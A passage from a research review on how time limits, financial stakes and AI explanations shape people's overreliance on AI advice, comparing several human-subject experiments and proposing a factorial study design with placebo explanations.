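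This account is plausible, but the experiment supports only part of it. The researchers assigned explanations at random, and people who received one rated the AI as more transparent. But the researchers did not assign transparency, trust or responsibility, so these attitudes might be a result of the switching instead of its cause. Someone who had followed the AI several times might afterwards have described it as competent and responsible to make sense of what they had done.

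Comparing people with and without explanations gives more direct evidence. The correlation between having an explanation and making harmful changes was 0.105, or about 0.3 extra harmful changes per 12 cars. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven. For helpful changes, the correlation was 0.039, or less than 0.1 extra changes per 12 cars. So this experiment doesn't establish that explanations increase harmful changes, though a modest increase is still possible.

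In the study by Matschak and colleagues, people who thought they understood the AI switched to its answers more often, whether those answers were right or wrong. The total association with transparency was almost identical for harmful and helpful changes, at 0.173 and 0.174. The researchers also emphasise that the indirect paths through trust and responsibility were significant only for the harmful changes.

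Responsibility is the part of this account most relevant to pressure. If explanations do harm by letting people feel that the AI is responsible for the result, then holding people accountable for their own decisions should reduce that harm. Matschak and colleagues recommend similar measures, including reminding users that the final decision is theirs and requiring them to justify switching to the AI's answer. An experiment could test this by varying both accountability and explanations. If the account is right, explanations should cause more harmful changes when people don't have to justify their decisions.

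### Persuasive text from a language model

A language model can write an argument for its answer, whereas highlighted words and SHAP values give readers fragments to interpret. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) tested whether more persuasive arguments make people rely more on the AI and make worse decisions.

In one experiment, 320 people each judged 20 cases. Half of them predicted whether a student would pass a course, and half predicted whether an adult earned more than a set income. Each case came with a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. A quarter of participants saw only the prediction, while the others also saw a text in one of three styles: neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Participants gave one answer per case and then learned whether it was right. Everyone earned a flat $5.

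The style of explanation affected how often people followed the AI (p = .03) but had no detectable effect on their accuracy (p = .44). Before collecting data, Marusich and colleagues had hypothesized that reliance would rise with persuasiveness, but the neutral text produced the clearest increase (p = .03 compared with the AI's prediction alone). The increase for the persuasive text was less certain (p < .09), and reliance seemed to taper off with the extremely persuasive text, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

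It may seem odd that people followed a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate. The AI was right on roughly 70% of cases, and each case had two possible answers, so

change in accuracy ≈ 0.7 × (rise in following right advice) − 0.3 × (rise in following wrong advice).

If people followed both right and wrong advice 5 points more often, accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which is hard to detect with 80 people per style. Accuracy would stay level if following wrong advice rose 2.3 times as much as following right advice. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. That pattern fits either a very small gain in accuracy or none. People may therefore have become worse at telling right advice from wrong even though accuracy stayed flat, and this would do more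 harm if the AI were right less often.

People also took longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive text. This time excluded the wait for the explanation, which appeared word by word with an average delay of about 0.06 seconds between words. At that rate, a 100-word text takes about six seconds to appear. This wait matters little without a time limit, but if people had ten seconds for the whole decision, it would leave only four to weigh the explanation, look at the case and choose an answer, so the same text could have a different effect.

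### Ten seconds per tissue image

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, varied time pressure among 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In both rounds, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

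The AI's estimate always came with explanations. The screen marked the cells the AI had detected and showed typical examples of each kind. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that these examples may have increased reliance, but they had no group without them. Their results therefore concern how time pressure affects reliance on explained advice.

People gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = .017). An increase of this size may be reasonable. The countdown made people less accurate when they estimated alone, and it makes sense to give more weight to advice when one's own estimate is less reliable.

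The increase may also be partly a product of the measure. Rosbach and colleagues didn't use the ordinary weight of advice, which can be negative when a person moves away from the advice. They used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% and the AI says 60%. Two weeks later, the pathologist ignores the AI but happens to say 35%. The ordinary weight is −0.25, but the version used in this study gives 5 ÷ (25 + 5) = 0.17. It counts any random difference between the two estimates as reliance, and hurried estimates probably vary more, so time pressure could raise this measure without raising reliance. In a separate regression that keeps the direction of the change, the AI's estimate also had more weight under the countdown (0.48 compared with 0.41). That makes a real increase more likely,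 although the researchers fitted a separate model for each condition and did not test the difference between the two weights.

More weight on the advice did not mean more harmful changes. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the proportion of tumour cells needed for a common DNA test. People followed wrong advice from the correct side to the wrong one in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these mistakes more severe, because their average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. But with only 19 cases in each condition, that difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

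They also tested whether the countdown changed the benefit of having the AI:

| Average error in percentage points | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| With explained AI advice | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Reduction | 1.81 | 3.06 |

The AI reduced errors by 1.25 points more under the countdown, but this interaction was not significant (p = .46). The test was probably less sensitive than it could have been, because its reported 108 degrees of freedom match an analysis of four separate groups of 28 people, although the same 28 people provided all four averages. Comparing each person with themselves is usually more precise. The AI always came in the second round, so practice could explain some of the reduction in both columns.

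Taken at face value, the estimate suggests that explained advice is at least as useful with time pressure as without it. The same was true of the logic puzzles, where a time limit lowered accuracy much more among people working alone.

### A chatbot at the start or at the end

Time pressure made little difference to how useful the AI was in the pathology study, but it made a large difference in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), where people used a chatbot to help them write an essay.

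The 393 participants played members of a city council. A company had polluted the city's water and was offering to help deal with it if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, then wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot, people without a time limit took 20 minutes on average.

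The researchers also varied when people could use the chatbot, which had access to all the documents. One group had it for the first third of the session, another for the last third, a third group throughout, and a fourth group never had it. This gave eight combinations of access and time. Participants were randomly assigned to the kind of access.

A language model graded the essays, adding a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness, and deducting points for errors, made-up information and repetition. One of the researchers also graded the essays of a sample of 100 participants. The researcher's and the model's judgements about whether a particular argument was present matched about 95% of the time.

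The effect of chatbot access depended on the time available (p < .001 for the interaction). With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who started alone. With 30 minutes, people who started alone tended to do better. Zhi and colleagues describe this difference as a trend, so the evidence that early access made essays worse is weaker than the evidence for the interaction. Extra time greatly improved the essays of people who started alone, but only modestly improved those of people who had the chatbot from the start.

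With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. They may have read less because the chatbot could summarise for them, which would help when time is short but waste a chance to read when there is plenty. The essay score can't fully separate reliance on the chatbot from better thinking, since an argument gets a point whether the writer worked it out or took it from the chatbot.

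A short session also meant less time with the chatbot. Access for a third of the session lasted just over 3 minutes in the short session and 10 minutes in the long one. The interaction could therefore reflect the length of access as well as the pressure to finish. Length of access can't fully explain it, though, because people with no chatbot also gained much more from the extra time than people with early access did.

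Zhi and colleagues' chatbot answered questions instead of proposing one answer to accept or reject, so the results don't translate into RAIR or RSR. The experiment also didn't vary explanations. But it shows that help can be useful under time pressure and less useful, or even harmful, without it. If the researchers had tested only the 10-minute version, they would have found good evidence for giving people a chatbot immediately and missed the reversal.

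### The group nobody measured

It is tempting to combine these results. Highlighting raised acceptance of right advice on hotel reviews, and a countdown raised the weight on advice in pathology, so perhaps highlighting under a countdown would raise reliance by the sum of the two. Even if the tasks and measures were identical, the experiments wouldn't support that conclusion:

| | No countdown | Countdown |
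|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | Schemmer and colleagues | – |
| With explanation | Schemmer and colleagues, Rosbach and colleagues | Rosbach and colleagues |

Together, the two experiments cover three of the four combinations of pressure and explanation. Neither gives people unexplained advice under a countdown, and estimating the interaction requires data from that condition.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both experiments used the same task and measured how often people responded appropriately to the advice. People score 50% with unexplained advice and no countdown, 60% with an explanation and no countdown, and 55% with an explanation and a countdown. The explanation then adds 10 points when there is no countdown, and the countdown costs 5 points when there is an explanation. Both effects are known exactly, but they are compatible with any of these:

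| Score with unexplained advice and a countdown | Effect of the explanation under the countdown | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | +20 points | +10 points |
| 45% | +10 points | 0 |
| 60% | −5 points | −15 points |

In the top row, the explanation helps twice as much under pressure, and in the bottom row, people under pressure would be better off without the explanation. Adding participants to either experiment would make the estimates of the known effects more precise, but wouldn't help to determine which row is correct.

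If we assume that the effects of pressure and explanations simply add up, we are choosing the middle row without evidence. Zhi and colleagues' essay study gives a reason not to assume this, because early access to the chatbot helped people who had 10 minutes but, if anything, held back people who had 30.

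## Why the experiments disagree

Higher pay reduced overreliance in the mazes but had little effect on people judging hotel reviews. A countdown made people accept more bad advice in the logic puzzles, while heatmaps on noisy pictures made no detectable difference at either level of workload. Four differences between the experiments could account for these mixed results: whether people can check the explanation, whether the pressure adds motivation or takes away time, whether people can do the task at all, and whether the explanation is as persuasive for wrong answers as for right ones.

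### Six experiments side by side

Haduong and Smith revised *Raising the Stakes* in 2025 and brought pressure and explanations together in a single experiment. Each participant saw the AI's answer alone, the answer with highlighted words, or the answer with a ChatGPT explanation. Everyone judged reviews under all three payment schemes: the 50-cent baseline, the 80-cent penalty and the 30-second limit. Here is that experiment alongside the others that combined pressure or workload with explained advice:

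| Task | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of advice | Pressure | Explanation | Prediction-only group | Interaction of pressure and explanation tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mazes | 83.5% (all maze sizes) | 75% | Bonus of 50 cents, not 1 cent | Highlighted path | Yes | No | Bonus and path each lowered overreliance |
| Logic puzzles | 66% untimed, 51% timed | 70% | Countdown | Symptom that leads to the medicine | No | No | Countdown raised overreliance on advice shown first |
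| Noisy pictures | Falls as noise rises | 80% | Mental workload | Heatmap | Yes | Yes, not significant | Workload lowered RSR, heatmap had no detectable effect |
| Tumour-cell estimates | Off by 14 points untimed, 15 timed | Answers are percentages | Ten-second countdown | Marked cells and examples | No | No | Countdown raised the weight on advice |
| Hotel reviews, 2024 | About 50% | 50% | Threatened loss of money | Highlighted words | In a separate experiment | No | High stakes raised RAIR without highlighting, no significant change with it |
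| Hotel reviews, 2025 | 51–54% | 50% | 80-cent penalty, or 30-second limit | Highlighted words, or generated text | Yes | No | Both pressures lowered RSR with generated text |

The accuracy figures for the logic puzzles include half marks for choosing the second-best medicine. For the 2025 hotel reviews, Haduong and Smith report that accuracy differed significantly between the three displays, but they print the same accuracy figures for all three. The printed figures are probably averages over the displays.

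The tumour-cell estimates have only one row because the two papers that report them, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* and *Stuck on Suggestions*, probably describe the same experiment. Both analyse 560 estimates, half of them timed, and their reliance figures are almost the same (0.49 rising to 0.55 in the first, 0.48 rising to 0.54 in the second). The second paper therefore doesn't count as a replication.

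Only the picture experiment tested whether the effect of the explanation depended on the pressure, and its estimate was imprecise. The experiments also differ in almost every column of the table, so more than one of the four reasons could often explain why two results disagree.

### Whether people can check the explanation

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the AI's answer is right. They compare this to computer science problems whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Similarly, tracing a path through a maze takes much less work than finding one.

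To support this, they sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether people could use the explanation to check the AI's answer, and whether people with the AI did better than either would alone, which is called complementary performance. In 21 of the results, people couldn't check the answer and didn't achieve complementary performance. In three more, people couldn't check the answer but did achieve it, as did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five, including the mazes, people could check the answer and achieved complementary performance.

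No result contradicts the theory, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results had been published. For instance, two of the tasks were multiple-choice questions about long texts, with written reasons as the explanation. Fok and Weld classed the reasons as checkable in the task with the interactive explanation and as uncheckable in the other. Someone who didn't know the results might have sorted some of the 29 differently.

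Fok and Weld illustrate a checkable explanation with a question about where Einstein was born, with the sentence naming Ulm highlighted in a trusted source. But Vasconcelos and colleagues used almost the same kind of explanation in their abandoned studies of Wikipedia questions, and it had no large effect, perhaps because people could skim for the answer. If so, a checkable explanation isn't enough, and checking must also be easier than doing the task, as the cost-benefit inequality implies.

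The written maze path is a second difficulty for Fok and Weld's theory, since it held the same information as the highlighted path but didn't reduce overreliance. They can explain this because, in their view, how easily people can check an explanation depends on its presentation as well as its content. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Unless researchers measure beforehand how quickly and accurately people can check an explanation, they can attribute any failure to reduce overreliance to the explanation being too hard to check.

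In the logic puzzles about alien medicines, overreliance on advice shown first rose by 18 points under the countdown, even though Swaroop and colleagues describe their explanation as easy to verify. This looks like a third counterexample, but Fok and Weld's discussion suggests a reason for it. They imagine a maze where the question is which of three exits has the shortest route, and conjecture that drawing a route to one exit wouldn't help much, whereas drawing the shortest route to all three would. The explanations in the puzzles were like a route to one exit, because they left out the alternatives.

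Fok and Weld don't discuss performance pressure directly, but they trace their idea to research on groups. In that research, a member who has the right answer can convince the others only with enough ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. When the advice comes from an AI, the person receiving it has to do the checking, and so needs the motivation and time. Higher stakes can increase motivation and a time limit can reduce the time available, but neither changes whether an explanation can be checked. On this view, higher stakes should increase the benefit of an explanation that shows the path through a maze, because people can check the path, but do little for one that colours words in a hotel review, because they can't check what the colours imply.

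The maze and hotel review experiments fit that prediction, but they differ in other ways too. In the maze experiments, the AI was right more often, participants gave one answer instead of two, and most could solve a maze without help. The comparison between highlighted and written paths is cleaner because the task stays the same, but nobody varied the bonus for participants who were given the written path.

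Researchers could also pair a maze with an explanation that people can't check, such as colours on the areas that most influenced the AI, with no route drawn. If those colours reduced overreliance as much as a full path when money was at stake, being able to check the explanation would not be why the experiments disagree.

### Whether pressure adds motivation or takes away time

Overreliance fell when the maze task offered a bonus and rose when the logic puzzles had a countdown. We would expect this contrast if the kind of pressure matters, but the experiments also differed in their tasks, explanations and definitions of overreliance.

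The 2025 hotel-review experiment allows a fairer comparison, because the same people worked under both kinds of pressure. With the 80-cent penalty, participants spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, so the penalty seemed to make them work harder. Among people who saw highlighted words, the penalty raised RAIR and left RSR about the same, while the time limit lowered both. This is the expected pattern, but Haduong and Smith report no significant test for these changes.

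Only people with generated text showed significant changes. Their RSR fell under the penalty (p = .016 after correction for multiple tests) and under the time limit (p = .009). If stakes help by increasing effort and time limits harm by preventing it, the two should not have had the same effect.

It is also unclear whether clocks do harm by leaving people too little time. In the logic puzzles, timed people who saw the advice first averaged 41 seconds per puzzle, well within the suggested 60. Haduong and Smith note that their participants rushed despite having plenty of time, and one participant reported going along with the AI on the timed reviews. A clock may make people feel they should hurry even when they have time to check the advice.

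This feeling doesn't necessarily make people less sure of their answers. The pathologists in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* relied more on the AI under time pressure, but their average confidence fell only from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale.

An experimenter could separate the two effects of a time limit by comparing a tight limit with a generous one. If both limits raised overreliance by the same amount, lack of time could not be the main cause. The account would also be hard to defend if a larger bonus made people study a checkable explanation for longer but accept just as much wrong advice.

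### Whether people can do the task at all

Trying harder helps only if it lets people find something useful. People working alone could solve most of the mazes. But in the 2025 hotel reviews, first answers were right 52% of the time at baseline and 54% with the penalty, despite the extra time. After the advice, accuracy was 55% in both conditions.

When asked how they had judged the reviews, 24 participants mentioned grammar, typos or punctuation, and 23 mentioned how specific the review was. Eight tried to sense human emotion in the text, which was little help because people had written both the real and the fake reviews. Several admitted to guessing.

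The AI's mistakes may also have been hard to spot. Haduong and Smith's 2024 experiments used 18 reviews, including two for practice. The AI labeled seven of the 11 fake reviews genuine and two of the seven genuine reviews fake. Most of its errors were therefore convincing fakes, which rereading may only make more convincing. The student judges in Ott and colleagues' study also tended to mistake fake reviews for genuine ones.

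The mazes and the hotel reviews are again the best pair for testing whether ability to do the task matters, but they are also the best pair for testing checkability. People judging the reviews can neither do the task well nor check the explanation, so this pair can't separate the two factors. The noisy pictures help a little, because people could usually recognise the object in the low-workload pictures, but heatmaps still had no detectable effect. This suggests that being able to do the task doesn't make an uncheckable explanation useful, though there may have been little room for improvement on those pictures.

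An example from Fok and Weld covers the opposite case, in which people are poor at the task but can check the advice. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories, and alone they are right 80% and 50% of the time. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them tell whether it is right. They accept its right answers and otherwise do the task themselves. If *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's accuracy alone, then

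accuracy with the AI = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*.

This gives 82% for Avery and 55% for Blake, assuming each is as accurate on images the AI gets wrong as on those it gets right. The gain is *a* × (1 − *h*), or 2 points for Avery and 5 for Blake, so the weaker person benefits more. People who perform near chance can therefore still benefit from advice if they can check it. Their low accuracy is a more serious obstacle when they can't, because they have only their own poor judgement to go on.

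How well people do alone also affects whether greater reliance is a mistake. Fok and Weld distinguish between outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice, and strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the person defers when the AI is more likely to be right. In the logic puzzles, the countdown widened the AI's lead over people working alone from 4 points to 19, so hurried people had more reason to defer to it. The overreliance measure is outcome-graded, so every bad recommendation they accepted still counts as a failure. In the hotel reviews, the AI was no more accurate than the participants, so they didn't have that reason to defer.

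This account would be wrong if higher stakes clearly improved final accuracy on a task where people perform near chance on their own and can't check the explanation. RAIR rose in the 2024 hotel reviews, but final accuracy didn't improve, so that result doesn't contradict the account. Haduong and Smith call for experiments on pressure in tasks where people do better than chance.

### Whether explanations favour right answers

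A maze path that goes through a wall gives people a reason to doubt the suggested exit, but ChatGPT could write a reason for either label on a hotel review. If its reasons are equally convincing for right and wrong labels, readers should accept more correct advice and more incorrect advice, so RAIR should rise and RSR should fall. Higher stakes wouldn't help much, because reading equally convincing reasons more carefully doesn't reveal which label is right.

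The 2025 experiment allows a useful comparison between generated text and highlighted words because the task and the pressures were the same for both. But the text was probably easier to understand, and it came from a different model than the advice did. Each display also had a different group of participants.

The results don't fit the idea that generated text is equally persuasive whether the AI's label is right or wrong. At baseline, the text improved both RAIR and RSR, although Haduong and Smith report a significant difference between the displays only for RSR. ChatGPT may have written weaker reasons when it had to defend a wrong label, and readers may have noticed. If so, the text gave them some evidence about the correct answer.

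Both pressures cancelled this advantage. Haduong and Smith suspect that the penalty made people more sceptical of the AI's advice because the text could seem generic. Scepticism could explain a lower RAIR, but it should have raised RSR, which fell instead. When both measures fall, people have become worse at telling right advice from wrong. Hasty reading could cause this under the time limit, but probably not under the penalty, when people spent longer on the advice. None of the four reasons explains this result well.

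The better evidence that explanations are equally persuasive for right and wrong predictions comes from an experiment without pressure. In Marusich and colleagues' exploratory analysis, generated explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. That experiment used a different language model and different tasks, so the explanations may differ in how much they favour right answers.

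Before adding any pressure, researchers could test whether the texts for the right and wrong labels are equally persuasive by showing people both texts for the same review and asking which is more convincing. If people chose the text for the right label much more than half the time, equal persuasion could not explain the results for those texts.

### Predictions for each kind of pressure

Of the four reasons, how easily people can check the explanation has the best support, because changing only the form of the maze path changed how much people overrelied on the AI. People's ability seems to matter most when they can't check the explanation. The kind of pressure probably matters too, but the results for generated text show that stakes and time limits don't always have opposite effects.

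Each entry in this table is a hypothesis that compares the benefit of an explanation under pressure with its benefit without pressure. The entries apply to advice shown together with the task.

| Hypotheses | People can check the explanation | People can't check the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | Helps more, unless most people already check at low stakes | Helps no more, though people take longer |
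| Time limit that leaves room for a check | Helps more, because people no longer have time to do the task alone | Helps no more, and people accept more advice, right or wrong |
| Time limit too short for a check | Helps less, and people accept more advice, right or wrong | Helps no more, and people accept more advice, right or wrong |
| Accountability for accuracy | Helps more, because people have a stronger reason to check | Does harm, because people can use it to justify accepting wrong advice |

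## How to set up conditions that separate pressure from explanation

To test these hypotheses, an experimenter has to vary pressure and explanations in the same study while holding everything else constant. This study has four pressure conditions: none, higher stakes, a time limit, and both together. It also has four displays: no advice, prediction-only advice, advice with a real explanation, and advice with a placebo explanation, which is text of the same length with no useful information. Each participant is assigned to one of the 16 combinations.

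### The task and the groups

The logic puzzles about sick aliens suit this study because most people can learn them and check an explanation against the rules. A null result with the fake hotel reviews would be hard to interpret, since extra effort hardly helps people on that task.

Each puzzle offers three medicines, only one of which the rules permit, so every answer is either right or wrong. To fit a short time limit, the experimenter shortens the rules until pilot participants working alone take about 35 seconds per puzzle and get about 75% right.

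Everyone first solves 20 puzzles alone, without pressure. In a second round, they solve the same 20 in a new order, with the pressure and display assigned to their group. Johnson used a similar procedure in *Raising the Stakes*, where people diagnosed invented creatures from pictures, and his pilot participants didn't notice the repeats. The first-round answers serve as the initial answers for RAIR and RSR, so the second round can show the advice together with the puzzle. Because people give these answers without pressure, pressure can't affect which cases are eligible.

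One drawback is that people may change an answer between rounds for reasons unrelated to the advice. The no-advice groups also do both rounds, so the experimenter can see how often that happens.

The AI's advice should be about as accurate as people are alone. If the advice is right on a share *a* of puzzles and people are right on a share *h*, each person has on average

20 × *a* × (1 − *h*) eligible cases for RAIR and 20 × (1 − *a*) × *h* for RSR.

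The two numbers are equal when *a* = *h*. With both at 75%, each person has 3.75 eligible cases of each kind. If the advice were right 90% of the time, only 1.5 would remain for RSR.

The groups allow these comparisons:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| No advice, with and without pressure | What pressure does to unaided skill |
| Prediction-only minus no advice | The value of the advice |
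| Placebo minus prediction-only | The effect of having any text to read |
| Real explanation minus placebo | The effect of what the explanation contains |
| Both pressures minus time limit alone | Whether stakes still matter when time is short |

The experimenter calculates each of the middle three differences at every level of pressure. If real explanations outperform placebos by more with a time limit than without one, their content is more useful under the time limit.

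No-advice groups are needed to tell whether pressure changes how well people use advice or only how well they do the task unaided. Suppose a time limit lowers accuracy with advice from 80% to 74%. If unaided accuracy falls from 75% to 60%, the advice has prevented most of the harm. If unaided accuracy stays at 75%, the time limit has made people use the advice worse. Haduong and Smith had no such groups. Leaving them out saves money, but Swaroop and colleagues instead made theirs half the size of the other groups. That would also work here, since the no-advice groups aren't used to compare explanations.

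### A placebo explanation

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from an experiment that Langer and colleagues ran at a library copier, described in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019). A researcher asked people to let her copy a few pages first. 60% agreed when she gave no reason, 94% when she said she was in a rush, and 93% when she said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

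Eiband and colleagues tested placebo explanations with a mock app that planned meals for a mother who disliked salad and recommended salad for her lunch. One placebo explanation was that the algorithm takes the user's age and weight into account. Four of the ten people given placebo explanations chose the salad, as did four of the ten given real ones and none of the ten given no explanation. The groups were tiny, and chance alone would produce a four-to-none split about 9% of the time. Still, the researchers sensibly concluded that later studies should compare real explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation.

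*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) provides better evidence. It used the same collection of hotel reviews as Haduong and Smith, with an AI that was right 87% of the time. Participants followed the AI's advice on 78.7% of reviews when the words that weighed most in its prediction were highlighted, and on 73.4% when the same number of random words were highlighted. The paper's accuracy figures imply a rate of about 65% with no highlighting. On that estimate, random highlighting raised acceptance by about 8 points, and meaningful highlighting added only another 5. Without the random-highlighting condition, researchers would have attributed all 13 points to the content of the explanation.

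For the alien puzzles, the real and placebo explanations should each be about 50 words long. The real one might begin, "Brain fog leads to low blood pressure. With migraine, thirst and bloating, low blood pressure is treated with tranquilizers." For each of the other two medicines, it then names a required symptom that the alien lacks. The placebo might begin, "The system compared this alien's symptoms with its treatment plan. Based on that comparison, the recommended medicine is tranquilizers." It continues in the same way, without mentioning any particular symptom or rule.

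When the advice is wrong, the real explanation has to contain a false step, such as a symptom that the alien doesn't have. This makes errors easier to find than with many real systems, so the study would estimate how much a good explanation can help. A worse explanation should help less.

A placebo explanation can also fail if it looks like a bad explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations for predictions about Eurovision songs. These people were less likely to follow the AI than people who got no explanation.

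*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) made placebos by attaching each explanation to a different case, which keeps length and style the same. Its judges were language models, so it didn't measure how people would react. In the alien puzzles, a swapped explanation would mention symptoms the alien doesn't have, and people would take it for an error. The vague text is safer, but the experimenter should still ask pilot participants how accurate they think the AI is with each display.

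The effect of a placebo explanation, a text with no useful information, may depend on pressure. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that Langer and colleagues found people accept uninformative reasons more readily for small favours. If people treat AI advice the same way, a placebo explanation will raise acceptance more at low stakes than at high stakes. The gap in acceptance between real explanations and prediction-only advice could then change with the stakes even if the real explanations were equally useful throughout. The design therefore needs a placebo group at every level of pressure.

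### The time it takes to read

The same time limit is tighter for people who get an explanation. A 50-word explanation takes about 12 seconds to read, so under a 30-second limit they have about 18 seconds left for the puzzle, while people who see only the prediction have nearly all 30.

The invented figures below show how misleading this can be. They include an extra group that sees only the prediction and has 18 seconds:

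| Right final answers | No limit | 30-second limit | 18-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 78% | 72% | 67% |
| Placebo | 75% | 64% | – |
| Real explanation | 85% | 74% | – |

Compared with prediction-only advice, the real explanation adds 7 points without a limit and only 2 with one. It looks as if hurried people get less out of the explanation. But compared with the placebo, it adds 10 points in both cases, so its content is as useful as ever. The missing 5 points are the cost of the reading time, which is also what people with only the prediction lose when their limit drops from 30 seconds to 18. Under the 30-second limit, the full account is

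+2 (net effect) = −5 (reading time) − 3 (presence of a text) + 10 (content).

There are several ways to deal with the problem:

| Approach | Time left for the puzzle | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds for everyone, compared with prediction-only | 18 seconds with the explanation, 30 without | Mixes content with lost time |
| 42 seconds for people with an explanation | 30 seconds for both | Anyone who skips the text gains 12 seconds |
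| Text appears 12 seconds before the clock starts | 30 seconds for both | The text means little without the puzzle, and if the puzzle is visible, people start solving it |
| 30 seconds for everyone, compared with the placebo | 18 seconds for both | People may stop reading once they notice that the text is empty |

I would use both comparisons and give everyone in them 30 seconds. The comparison with prediction-only advice shows designers the effect of adding an explanation under a fixed deadline, since a nurse with 30 seconds to decide doesn't get 12 more when the screen has more text. The comparison with the placebo tests the effect of the explanation's content. Adding the 18-second group would require one more condition, but it would measure the effect of the lost time.

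None of these approaches controls for differences in reading speed. With a 30-second limit, someone who needs 20 seconds to read the text has only 10 left. The experimenter can time people on a practice text beforehand and check whether slow readers account for most of any harm.

### Raising the stakes and nothing else

In Haduong and Smith's timed condition, participants earned nothing for a right answer given after 30 seconds, so the condition changed the stakes as well as the time available. In the new study, the payment depends only on whether the answer is right. After 30 seconds, the screen closes and the last option selected counts as the answer. If the participant has selected nothing, the answer counts as wrong.

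A firm time limit also has an advantage over a suggested limit like the one in the original alien puzzles, because a suggested limit lets each person decide how much pressure to accept. The new study fixes the number of puzzles instead of the session length, so that people without a time limit don't hurry to fit more in.

Penalties need equal care, because they add little pressure once participants have little left to lose. Haduong and Smith guaranteed participants $20 an hour, or about $10 for a study of roughly half an hour, and topped up anyone who earned less. A person who was right on 55% of reviews would have earned about $9.72 from the base pay of $6 and the three payment schemes, before a separate survey bonus of up to $3.85. If participants knew about the guarantee, those near or below $10 had little or nothing to lose from another mistake. The 2024 version had a similar flaw, since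 most people would have emptied the high-stakes pot partway through.

Both problems disappear if the fair wage is a fixed payment that nobody can lose, and the pot on top of it is large enough to cover every possible mistake:

| Pressure | Fixed extra | Pot | Loss per wrong answer | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.75 | $1 | 5 cents | None |
| Higher stakes | – | $10 | 50 cents | None |
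| Time limit | $6.75 | $1 | 5 cents | 30 seconds |
| Both | – | $10 | 50 cents | 30 seconds |

Someone who gets 15 of the 20 puzzles right keeps $7.50 under either payment scheme. If the schemes paid differently, people in the high-stakes groups might try harder because they felt well paid, or people in the other groups might drop out more often. *When Thinking Pays Off* also kept overall pay equivalent while varying what earned a bonus.

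Johnson's experiment changed several things at once between its low-stakes and high-stakes groups, so we can't tell which caused the rise in overreliance. The high-stakes group could earn £4.50 instead of £1.50, but needed 90% accuracy instead of 75% to keep the full bonus. It also read that the disease was life-threatening, while the low-stakes group read that it was mild. The accuracy thresholds also changed how much participants could earn by following the AI. Someone who accepted all its advice would have been right 70% of the time. Under the announced rules, that earned part of the bonus at low stakes, where payment started at 60%, and nothing at high stakes, where it started at 75%.

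Before running all 16 groups, the experimenter should run a pilot to check whether 50 cents changes behaviour. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions with chatbots, ran one pilot without accuracy bonuses and another with them. Average accuracy in mathematics was higher with bonuses in 19 of 27 comparisons, a modest difference.

### Keeping trust steady

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that people's trust in a model depends on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they see. Feedback after each puzzle would therefore change trust during the study, and could do so differently in each group. People under a time limit would see themselves fail more often and might conclude that they needed the AI. So participants should get feedback only during practice, which includes one wrong answer from the AI. The experimenter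 also has to hide the pot until the end, because participants would otherwise see the balance fall after each mistake.

People's trust in an AI can change during a study even without feedback. Ten of Haduong and Smith's participants reported relying on the AI more after its first few answers matched their own. Because early errors can put people off an AI, Swaroop and colleagues made its first two recommendations correct for everyone, and Johnson did the same with the first six. Starting with two correct recommendations seems enough here, with the other 18 puzzles in random order so that any change in trust doesn't always affect the same ones.

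Telling participants how accurate the AI is can itself increase their reliance on it. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, people followed the advice more when the screen showed an accuracy figure, even when that figure was 50%.

### One kind of pressure per person

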